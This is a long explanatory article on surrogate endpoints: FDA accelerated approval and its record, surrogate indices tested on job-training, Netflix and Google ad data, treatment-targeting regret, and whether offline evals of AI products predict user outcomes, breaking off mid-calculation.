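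In the osteoporosis entry, bone density can support approval of a drug for men, but only after the same drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. This is a careful use of the proxy because the regulator is extending a known drug to new patients, which requires much less trust in the proxy than approving a new drug would.

### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while trials of new drugs ran their course. The route works as follows:

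1. A company develops a drug for a serious condition that existing treatments don't handle well.
2. It shows that the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and the company sells it while running a confirmatory trial.
4. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

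*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) counts 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half of them had become regular approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 104 drugs still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those trials had missed their original completion date.

Congress tightened the rules at the end of that year, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can withdraw an approval faster. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) describes draft guidance on what "underway" means. Kaltenboeck and colleagues summarise the guidance as requiring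 a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and patients already enrolling. Timing matters because a trial is harder to run once the drug is on sale. Few patients will accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug.

Doctors can also take a long delay as a sign that a drug may be less beneficial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval by August 2024, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest.

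### HIV, blood pressure and cholesterol

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is probably the proxy that has saved the most time when patients urgently needed treatment. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding the drug indinavir to two older drugs suppressed the virus in many more people and cut the share who developed AIDS or died from 11 to 6 per cent within about a year. As doctors adopted such combinations, the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997.

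The formal statistics were less impressive than that history. Researchers pooled 16 trials of an older class of HIV drugs, with about 13,000 patients, and found that drugs with similar effects on viral load could differ in their effects on illness and death. Viral load has still worked better than the other obvious proxy, the CD4 count. In two large trials, interleukin-2 raised the count but did not prevent illness or deaths. The count partly reflects the damage done by the virus that causes the disease, and a drug can raise it without acting on the virus.

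Blood pressure has much more trial evidence supporting its use as a proxy. The reporting standard *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* reprints, as a model, a trial report that justifies this use by citing a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. A 10 mm Hg reduction lowered major cardiovascular events by about a fifth and deaths from any cause by 13 per cent.

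At a similar blood pressure, though, calcium channel blockers prevented strokes somewhat better than other drugs but prevented heart failure less well. Blood pressure is therefore a good guide to whether a drug beats a placebo, but a weaker guide to which of two drugs is better when both lower it equally. The hospital in the earlier example has the harder task of comparing two treatments, because both the AI and the doctors treat their patients. A proxy that can distinguish treatment from no treatment may still be too coarse to show whose treatment is better.

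The main evidence for LDL cholesterol as a proxy first came from statins. In 26 trials with about 170,000 people, each reduction of 1 mmol per litre lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 22 per cent. Because that result could have been peculiar to statins, it mattered whether ezetimibe, which stops the gut absorbing cholesterol, had a similar effect. The FDA approved ezetimibe in 2002 because it lowered LDL, and in 2014 a trial of 18,144 patients found that it reduced the share who had such events over seven years from 34.7 to 32.7 per cent. The benefit was small, but about what the statin results implied for a modest fall in LDL. A third class, the PCSK9 inhibitors, lowered LDL much further and also prevented heart attacks.

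The FDA was right to accept LDL cholesterol as a proxy for ezetimibe's benefit, but patients took the drug for twelve years before anyone could be sure. LDL has failed as a proxy for other drugs, such as torcetrapib. The related drug evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 30 per cent but did not prevent heart attacks in a trial of some 12,000 people. The FDA's term "lipid-lowering" also covers drugs for which LDL has not proved reliable.

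### What do the reliable proxies share?

In all three cases, researchers had measured the true outcome in many trials before they relied on the proxy alone. Blood pressure and LDL also predicted the true outcome across drugs that work in different ways, so it is unlikely that some other property of one drug produced the benefit. The causal path from proxy to harm is also short. HIV destroys the immune system, LDL builds up in artery walls, and high pressure damages vessels directly. A drug has fewer ways to break the link when the path is short, although torcetrapib shows that a drug can still do harm by another route.

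The FDA sometimes accepts less evidence than this. The same reporting standard reprints an example from a trial in patients with high parathyroid hormone, where the agency had agreed to a 30 per cent fall in the hormone as the main measure. The investigators acknowledged that no published data showed a clinical benefit from such a fall. They had studies in which people with very high levels died more often. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats also rested on a correlation of this kind.

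The hospital's blood protein has little in common with the three successes. The evidence linking it to survival comes mainly from past patients, the AI uses many drugs at once, and the outcome comes ten years after the test.

### The record outside cancer

Joshua Wallach and colleagues checked how much evidence supports the FDA's list of surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) covers 37 surrogates that trials used as their main measure, across 32 diseases. For 22 of the surrogates (59 per cent), the team found no meta-analysis of trials comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on a clinical outcome. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses in total.

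Those 54 studies examined 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome, and reported a correlation or an R² for 59 of them. Only 10 of the 59 had at least one result that met the team's threshold for strong evidence, an R² of 0.72 or more, which Germany's IQWiG also uses. For the remaining 50 pairs, the studies reported other statistics, such as slopes, and 26 of these pairs had at least one statistically significant result.

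Craven (2024), in *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*, reports that 17 of the 22 surrogates without a meta-analysis were ones the FDA considers fit for traditional approval, where it asks for no confirmation afterwards. Wallach told Craven that he would expect the evidence to exist already in such cases. These surrogates may still be valid, since some measurements are so close to the disease that nobody has thought a large pooled analysis worthwhile, and companies may hold unpublished evidence. Joseph Ross, the study's senior author, wants the agency to publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate, or to state that there is none.

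The count could also overstate how often the FDA was right. The agency removes a surrogate from its table when confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit, so a count based on the current table misses some past mistakes. Comparisons between trials also suggest that surrogates tend to exaggerate benefits. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as the main measure show benefits more than 40 per cent larger than trials that measure what matters to patients, although the confidence interval extends down to 5 per cent.

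### The record in cancer

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* reports that only 50 of the 206 the FDA granted between 2013 and 2024 were for other conditions. Researchers have also done more to follow up on cancer approvals than on any others.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers every accelerated approval of a cancer drug from 2013 to 2017, so each drug had more than five years of follow-up. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers more years but counts only longer survival as a benefit. Both papers count "indications" (one drug for one use), so a drug that treats three cancers can appear three times.

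| | Liu and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals followed | 46, from 2013–2017 | 90, from 2012–2020 |
| Counted as a benefit | Longer survival or better quality of life | Longer survival |
| Benefit shown | 20 (43%) | 27 (30%) |
| No benefit shown | 19 (41%) | 30 (33%) |
| Not known | 7 (15%) | 33 (37%) |

Both studies start from a complete list of decisions, unlike accounts of the famous failures. The success rate would be 43 per cent in the first study and 30 per cent in the second if none of the drugs with unknown results worked, and 59 and 67 per cent if all of them did. The two sets of decisions overlap, so the estimates are not independent. For 11 of the 33 unknown results in the second study, the company had run only single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the drug, so they cannot show whether it helped anyone live longer.

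The low rate is consistent with the evidence on trial-level surrogacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA carried out for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival.

### Can one surrogate confirm another?

The FDA converts many accelerated approvals to regular ones without evidence that the drug extends life. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 19 were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on the response rate, which is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Naci and colleagues similarly found that 26 of 51 conversions relied on surrogates, and in 15 of those 26 the drug had shown no survival benefit.

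Progression-free survival is a weak check on the response rate because both depend on tumour size. A drug that shrinks tumours will usually delay their growth too, whether or not the patient lives longer. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 new drugs lengthen life. The FDA approves 32 of these and 30 of the other 60 because they shrink tumours, so 52 per cent of the approved drugs lengthen life. If a second surrogate were an independent test of the same quality, the share would rise to 63 per cent among the drugs that passed it. But if the second test passes 95 per cent of the approved drugs that lengthen life and 95 per cent of those that don't, the share stays at 52 per cent. A survival trial that passes 80 per cent of the first group and 2.5 per cent of the second would raise it to 97 per cent.

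A second trial on a surrogate still has some value. It can show that the original effect was a fluke, as happened with bevacizumab, and a randomised trial may pick up deaths that a single-arm study would miss. But it doesn't establish whether a drug's effect on the tumour predicts survival, which the FDA originally had to guess.

### Was it wrong to approve drugs that mostly failed?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that waiting for final outcomes leads to deaths and that surrogates bring good drugs to patients sooner. Accelerated approval gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the route brought its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) to patients about three years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of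 life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient.

A regulator can be right to accept a proxy that fails more often than it succeeds, because the decision also depends on how much the good drugs help and how much the bad ones hurt. Suppose a drug that works adds six months to a patient's life, and one that doesn't takes away one month through side effects. Early approval then breaks even if one drug in seven works, so a success rate of 30 per cent is more than enough. If the drugs that don't work take away three months instead, one in three has to work to break even, and 30 per cent falls just short.

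Naci and colleagues estimated how the 90 treatments affected Medicare patients' survival. About 179,000 patients received them before the FDA converted or withdrew the approvals, or before the end of 2020. The patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life in total, an average of about five months each. But three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and four of the 90 treatments appeared to shorten lives.

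Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. US analysts who assess the value of drugs commonly accept $100,000 to $150,000 for a year in good health. The cost per year of life gained ranged from $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer. These estimates depend on a model that assumed no gain from drugs without survival data, so they may understate the benefit. Part of the cost came from slow confirmation. If early access had lasted no longer than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, each year of life gained would have cost about $179,000.

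Defenders of the route also cite evidence from patients outside trials. In *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, To, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that patients did better on most of the drugs studied than on existing treatments. Most of the team work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs. A more serious problem is that doctors chose who received the new drugs, so some of the difference may arise because those patients were healthier to begin with. Confirmatory trials are needed largely because such comparisons are unreliable.

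Critics also argue that weak surrogates persist because the incentive to test them ends at approval. A company with a drug on the market has little to gain from a survival trial and may lose its sales. It also has little reason to pay for validating a surrogate that its rivals could then use. This account of the incentives seems right to me, and it doesn't conflict with the case for speed. Early approval can be worthwhile on average even if doctors can't tell the few excellent drugs from the useless ones without trials of the true outcome.

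### A harder line on survival

The 2022 law strengthens the duty to run confirmatory trials, but only for accelerated approvals. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults from 2006 to 2025. Between the first five years and the last five, the share of approvals based on overall survival fell from 40 to 18.7 per cent, while the share based on response rate rose from 10 to 42.6 per cent. The share based on progression-free survival changed little, from 36.7 to 32.9 per cent. In recent years, most approvals based on a surrogate were regular approvals, which carry no duty to run a confirmatory trial.

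Part of this shift happened because single-arm trials are quick. They can show that a drug shrinks tumours, since tumours seldom shrink without treatment. The share of approvals based on these trials rose from 12.9 to 37.2 per cent. But the response rate usually predicts survival less well than progression-free survival does, as the trials in advanced colorectal cancer showed.

The FDA has since begun to put more weight on survival. In draft guidance from August 2025, it asks companies to assess overall survival in randomised cancer trials even when it isn't the main measure, and to plan how they would detect harm. That would help identify drugs like venetoclax, which delayed the progression of myeloma even though more of the patients taking it died. In October 2025 the agency announced a review of surrogates it had already accepted.

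In November 2026, the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab even though the drug had improved a proxy for survival. Ivonescimab blocks PD-1, a brake on the immune system, and VEGF, the blood-vessel growth signal that bevacizumab also blocks. Summit Therapeutics tested it with chemotherapy in HARMONi, a trial in people with a genetically defined form of lung cancer that had progressed after a targeted drug. Ivonescimab delayed progression or death by more than two months (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*), but the planned analysis of overall survival did not reach statistical significance.

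Summit applied for approval even though the FDA had warned it that its data were too weak (Bloomberg Law, *Summit Seeks Cancer Drug's Approval Despite US Regulator Warning*, 2025). The company could cite a later analysis with longer follow-up, in which the death rate was 24 per cent lower with ivonescimab (secwatch.observer, *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC*, 2026). The agency wanted a statistically significant gain, not a trend or an analysis devised after the fact (MarketWatch, *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs*, 2026). A company that can choose when to analyse its data has more chances of a lucky result.

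The FDA approves drugs on response rates from single-arm trials, yet it turned down HARMONi, a randomised trial that showed a clear delay in progression. The difference is that HARMONi also measured survival itself. When the true outcome is available but inconclusive, a proxy that predicts it only moderately well can't add much, especially for a drug that works partly like bevacizumab.

The refusal could still prove harmful, because other trials of ivonescimab look better. *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (Gardner, 2026) reports that patients in one trial lived longer on ivonescimab than on Keytruda. About two weeks after the refusal, Summit announced results from 603 patients with another type of lung cancer. Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026) gives a median of 10.4 months without progression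 on ivonescimab and chemotherapy, against 6.4 months on Keytruda and chemotherapy. The survival difference in that trial is not yet statistically significant. Patients in these two trials had different cancers or earlier treatment from those in HARMONi, so the results make a survival benefit for HARMONi's patients more plausible but don't establish it.

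## Can early signals predict a long-run effect?

Checking a proxy against finished trials requires many trials with known long-run results, and the hospital may have none for its blood protein. But it has records of thousands of past patients, including their early test results and how long they lived. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine such records with a new experiment. A surrogate index combines several early measurements into a prediction of the long-run outcome, which serves as a single proxy.

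The old records must contain the early measurements and the outcome, but they needn't show which treatment anyone received. The new experiment supplies the treatment and the early measurements. The method works as follows:

1. In the old records, learn how the early measurements predict the long-run outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the new experiment, in both groups.
3. Subtract one group's average prediction from the other's.

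Let S be the early measurements, X the characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age, and Y the true outcome. Then:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], calculated in the old records

estimated effect on Y = average index in the AI's group − average index in the doctors' group

If the prediction is a linear formula, this amounts to multiplying the treatment effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight and adding the results.

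The hospital based its earlier estimate of 4.5 extra survivors per hundred on the protein alone. Suppose it also scans every patient's heart at six months. The survival rates below come from its old records, and the patient counts come from the new experiment.

| Early results | Ten-year survival in old records | Doctors' patients, per 100 | AI's patients, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein normal, heart healthy | 80% | 36 | 39 |
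| Protein normal, heart weak | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| Protein high, heart healthy | 45% | 44 | 26 |
| Protein high, heart weak | 20% | 11 | 14 |
| Predicted survivors | | 53.5 | 52.0 |

The index now predicts 1.5 fewer survivors per hundred patients. The AI's patients still have better protein results, but 35% of them have a weak heart, compared with 20% of the doctors' patients.

The main argument for using several measurements is that each one may pick up an effect that the others miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. A misleading advertisement can attract many clicks from people who are not interested in the product. If the advertiser also measures how long visitors stay on the website, the prediction is less likely to be wrong.

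### What can go wrong with the prediction

The two groups have to be comparable at the start, which randomisation ensures. If doctors instead sent their weakest patients to the AI, the estimated harm from the AI would include the effects of those patients' weak hearts.

The treatment must also affect the long-run outcome only through what the early measurements capture. This is Prentice's main criterion, applied to the whole set of measurements. If the AI's drugs also damaged the kidneys, for example, an index built from protein and heart results would miss the deaths this caused.

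*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause shared by the early measurements and the long-run outcome can violate the same criterion, even if the entire effect passes through those measurements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for estimating long-run effects when such hidden causes exist.

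Finally, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. Suppose a new drug now rescues some patients whose protein stays high, raising survival by 15 percentage points in both of the "protein high" rows. Normalising the protein then improves survival by less than before, and the AI's true effect is a loss of 3.75 survivors per hundred. Adding 15 points to every row would not bias the estimate, because it would raise both groups' averages equally. Athey and colleagues also show that a change in the relation matters little if the treatment hardly affects the early measurements.

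The hospital can't test these assumptions with the two datasets alone. The old records don't include the treatment and the new experiment doesn't yet include the long-run outcome, so any pattern in the data is compatible with the assumptions. To test them, researchers need a case where they already know the treatment, the early measurements and the long-run outcome.

### Nine years of job training

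Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside County randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run results for Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict average employment over the nine years. They then applied these estimates to Riverside and compared the result with assuming that the average effect so far would continue.

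| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came close to the true effect of 6.4 points, while the simple estimate was almost twice the true effect. The programme's effect faded, and the index allowed for this because early employment in the other counties had only partly lasted. The index did about as well for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

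This result is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks because the outcome was an average over all nine years, so the first six quarters made up a sixth of what the index had to predict. An analyst at the time also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough, and stopping after four would have given 4.7 points.

Athey and colleagues also used the complete data to test the assumptions. With six quarters of measurements, they found no clear sign that the programme affected long-run employment except through these early results. But the relation between early and long-run results differed between places. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early results, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. Riverside's programme had urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis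 on training.

The index therefore gave a good answer even though one of its assumptions was false. That is reassuring about small violations. But if we drop the assumptions and allow that the programme could have affected employment by other routes, the six-quarter data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched known long-run effects, so that evaluators of the next job-training programme could use one of them. The library would help most with programmes similar to those already in it.

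### Two months at Netflix

Online companies can check an index far more often, because they run thousands of randomised experiments (A/B tests) on their users. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The researchers used each user's first 14 days to predict the average over 63 days, so the long run in this study was only about two months.

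The index and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. However, always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79 per cent of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. The first 14 days also made up 22 per cent of the period that the index was used to predict.

The index identified 65 per cent of the versions that had a significant benefit at 63 days. When it indicated a benefit, the 63-day result confirmed it 79 per cent of the time, and it never indicated a benefit for a version that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix can accept missing a third of its good ideas, because two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many experiments. In a hospital, running more experiments would not so easily make up for missing an effective treatment.

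### When early revenue is misleading

Early and late effects usually have the same sign on online platforms, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the views of 26 experts from companies and universities. The experts thought published studies overstate how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories. But they agreed that reversals are more common when a company changes the quality of its content or tries to get more money from its users. When Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

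Google found a similar conflict with ads on its search pages. Showing more ads can raise revenue immediately, but users may learn to ignore them. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5 per cent at first, and users gradually become 8 per cent less likely to click. A short test would show a gain, but revenue would end up 3.4 per cent lower than before the change (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966).

To measure this learning, Google had to separate it from the immediate effect of having more ads on the page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to do this. In the first, a random group sees the changed ads for several months, and then everyone sees the same ads again. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the users have learned. The second method gives results sooner. Each day, Google shows the changed ads to a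 new random group for that day only, and compares that group with users who have seen those ads for months. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, so a difference in clicking reflects their past experience.

These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. This is Google's own account, but Google depends on advertising revenue, so it had a strong incentive to find the opposite.

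Google found early signals that predicted some long-run effects. Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen, which Google could measure quickly from the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. The researchers had very few studies to learn this relation from, since each took about three months. Their model predicted the effects of many changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

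Sigerson and colleagues likewise warn against applying an index from one type of experiment to another. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer mean that people liked the product. They also warn that an index's confidence interval is often too narrow, because it covers random variation but not the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

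### Choosing whom to treat

All of these tests concern average effects, which can show whether a change is worth making for everyone. The hospital's AI has a harder task, because it chooses a treatment for each patient. A proxy that predicts the average effect correctly can still lead the AI to treat the wrong people.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, measure this loss as surrogate regret. It is the average outcome under the best rule for the true outcome, minus the average outcome under the best rule for the proxy:

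regret = E[τ(X) × (π_Y(X) − π_S(X))]

Here τ(X) is the treatment's effect on the true outcome for people with characteristics X. π_Y(X) is 1 if the rule based on the true outcome treats such people and 0 if it doesn't, and π_S(X) is the same for the rule based on the proxy. The regret comes only from people whom one rule treats and the other does not.

Suppose a new drug helps every type of patient on both the protein and survival, but by different amounts.

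| Patients | Number | Extra patients with normal protein, per 100 treated | Extra survivors, per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Older | 50 | 16 | 4 |

If the hospital has enough of the drug for everyone, both rules treat all 100 patients and the regret is zero. The proxy also passes a strict test that rules out the surrogate paradox, because the drug's effects on the protein and on survival have the same sign in each group.

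Now suppose the hospital can treat only 50 patients. An AI that selects patients by the protein gives the drug to the older ones, whose protein improves most, and saves two lives. Treating the younger patients would have saved four, so the regret is two lives per hundred patients. Choosing the 50 at random would have saved three on average. The proxy correctly shows that the drug helps everyone, but it ranks the patients in the wrong order, which matters when the supply is limited.

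Xu and colleagues therefore recommend two further measures. Surrogate gain compares the proxy's rule with treating nobody, and is two lives per hundred here. Surrogate efficiency compares the rule with choosing patients at random, and is minus one here, so the hospital would do better choosing at random. Estimating any of these measures requires data on the true outcome.

The hospital might avoid the mistake with a surrogate index that takes age into account. In this example, each extra normal protein result corresponds to two-thirds of a life saved among younger patients, but only a quarter among older ones. If the old records reflect that difference, the AI can rank patients by predicted gain in survival instead of improvement in protein results, and will choose the younger patients.

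*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) supports this approach. It compares several ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing them by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. A rule based on a surrogate index gave results similar to one based on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

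Xu and colleagues tested their measures on data from about 25 million users in advertising experiments run by Criteo. The true outcome was a purchase, and one proxy was a visit to the advertiser's website. The regret, which they describe as consistently small, was considerable relative to the gain. With a budget to show ads to 5 per cent of users, one version of the visit-based rule produced about 421 extra purchases per million users, while the rule based on purchases would have produced 616. With a budget for 20 per cent, the figures were 650 and 744. The proxy therefore performed worse with the smaller budget, even though a website visit comes just before a purchase.

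### Can an algorithm find a good proxy?

If the available proxies are poor, researchers can try to build a better one from data. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) look for a formula that turns early measurements into a single score, which a trial can use in place of the true outcome. They fix the formula before the trial begins and exclude characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age, because the treatment can't change them and someone could use them to manipulate the result. This makes the score more acceptable to a regulator than a surrogate index, but also more limited.

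Choosing the score that best predicts the outcome in past patients can favour measurements that the treatment doesn't affect. Another method is to choose a score that gives the correct average effect, but this requirement is too easy to meet. In the example of younger and older patients, counting each extra normal protein result as 0.43 of a life gives the correct average of six extra survivors per hundred. Any other measurement that the drug changes, even hair loss, would also give the correct average if multiplied by a suitable number.

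Margueritte and colleagues instead look for a score that gives the right effect for each type of patient. They use past data to simulate each person's early measurements with and without the treatment, and predict the outcome from both. They then choose the formula that minimises:

E[(effect on Y for people with characteristics X − effect on the score for the same people)²]

No algorithm can predict a long-run effect from early measurements that lack the necessary information. A score based on the protein alone can't work for both age groups, because a normal result adds more to a younger patient's chance of survival. If the score counts each normal result as 0.43 of a life, it predicts about 5 extra survivors per hundred younger patients and 7 per hundred older ones, but the true figures are 8 and 4. Leaving age out does no harm if age changes a patient's chance of survival but not how much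 a better reading adds to it. A good score is also impossible if the treatment affects the outcome directly, or if the early measurements are only rough signs of the process that matters.

Choosing different measurements can sometimes solve the problem. Margueritte and colleagues suggest measuring the same things before and after treatment, so that the later readings contain what mattered about the patient at the start. The hospital, for example, could repeat its heart and kidney function tests as well as the protein test.

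Margueritte and colleagues tried their method on a randomised trial of a programme for premature babies with low birth weight. The true outcome was IQ at three years, and the early signals were measures of development up to the age of two, when children are too young for the IQ test. The programme had raised IQ by about 6.5 points in the children set aside for checking. All ten methods they compared correctly predicted a benefit, with average estimates from 4.7 to 7.8 points. The best of their own methods had the smallest typical error, at 1.35 points, but the margins of error overlapped so much that the ranking could be due to chance.

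The formulas were derived from 70 per cent of the children in the trial and checked on the other 30 per cent. Both groups had received the same programme in the same years, so the relation between early development and later IQ was unlikely to differ between them. The prediction also covered only one year, whereas the hospital has to predict ten, and its AI may prescribe drugs that no past patient has taken.

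## Can offline tests show that a change to an AI system helps users?

A surrogate index still requires giving people a treatment and waiting a while. Companies that build AI products would like to decide on a change before it affects any user. A team that rewrites a chatbot's instructions or replaces its model can first run the new version on a stored set of tasks and score the answers. Developers call this an offline evaluation, or eval, and often use a second AI model, the AI judge, to do the scoring. An A/B test on real users is slower, and a company has a limited number of users to divide among its experiments.

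In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks which changes a team can release to everyone ("ship") without an A/B test. He treats each change like a clinical trial, with the eval score as the proxy and what happens to users as the true outcome. In his main example, a customer-support assistant, the eval measures how often the assistant's replies resolve a request correctly under company policy. The true outcome is how often the customer's problem is solved without a human agent taking over or the customer coming back within seven days.

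### Four meanings of "valid"

A team that calls its eval valid may mean any of four things.

| Level | What researchers compare | Question about the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same replies | Does the judge pass the replies that people consider correct? |
| System | Scores of different AI models and people's preferences among them | Do people prefer the models that score higher? |
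| User | The proxy and the outcome in the same person (Prentice's approach) | At a given proxy value, does the outcome still depend on the version? |
| Change | Effects of many changes on the eval and on users | Do changes that raise the score more also solve more problems? |

Teams usually check whether offline scores track user outcomes across individual outputs or across whole systems, but the decision to ship a change depends on whether its effect on the offline score predicts its effect on users. Drug research calls the equivalent test trial-level surrogacy, which checks across many trials whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate measure predicts its effect on the true outcome.

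A judge can agree perfectly with human raters and still be a poor guide to what helps users. Suppose a team makes the assistant quote the relevant policy in full before it answers. The judge rightly marks more replies as correct, and human raters agree, so the eval score rises. But many customers give up halfway through the quotation and ask for a human, so fewer problems are solved.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a team used an AI judge to check the explanations that a video service attaches to its recommendations. The judge agreed well with people, but the team still ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members to measure the effect on users. Sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3 per cent. The test compared explanations with no explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations with better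 scores would help more.

Prentice's criterion is little use here because no single person has both measurements. The eval scores replies to stored tasks, while the outcome is measured on live customers. Schultzberg also proves that even if a team could check the criterion, it wouldn't show whether a change helps users. In his proof, every change raises the proxy by 1 or 2 points, and the outcome depends on the change only through the proxy, as the criterion requires. But the strength and direction of that dependence vary between changes, so half of the changes help users and half harm them, whether the proxy rises by 1 point or 2. Conversely, effects on the eval can match effects on users exactly even when the criterion fails in every trial.

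Stored tasks also leave out how users react to a model's answers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that a benchmark tests both versions on the same prompts, whereas live users respond to what the model has just written, so each version receives a different mix of prompts. For example, if a new version gives shorter answers, users may ask more follow-up questions than the stored set contains.

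A team could test a change on users simulated by another AI model. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude that such a test depends on assumptions to be correct, while an A/B test on people is correct by design. They add that these assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated users would be most useful.

### How noise hides a real relation

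To learn how an eval relates to the outcome, a team needs a log of past changes that went through both the eval and an A/B test. Both results contain random error. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variation across changes that comes from real differences between them rather than from random error.

In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and random error adds 1, so the reliability is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The true effects on users are much smaller, with a variance of 0.09. Random error adds another 0.09, which makes the reliability 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6, the log will show only:

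0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that took this figure at face value might discard a useful eval.

Schultzberg corrects for the noise much as Daniels and Hughes did for medical trials. If the errors in the eval and the A/B test are unrelated, they inflate the two variances but leave the covariance unchanged on average. The team knows roughly how large the errors are from the standard errors of its past tests, so it can subtract the average error variance from each observed variance. In the example the squared covariance is 0.216, and the calculation becomes:

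uncorrected R² = 0.216 ÷ (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

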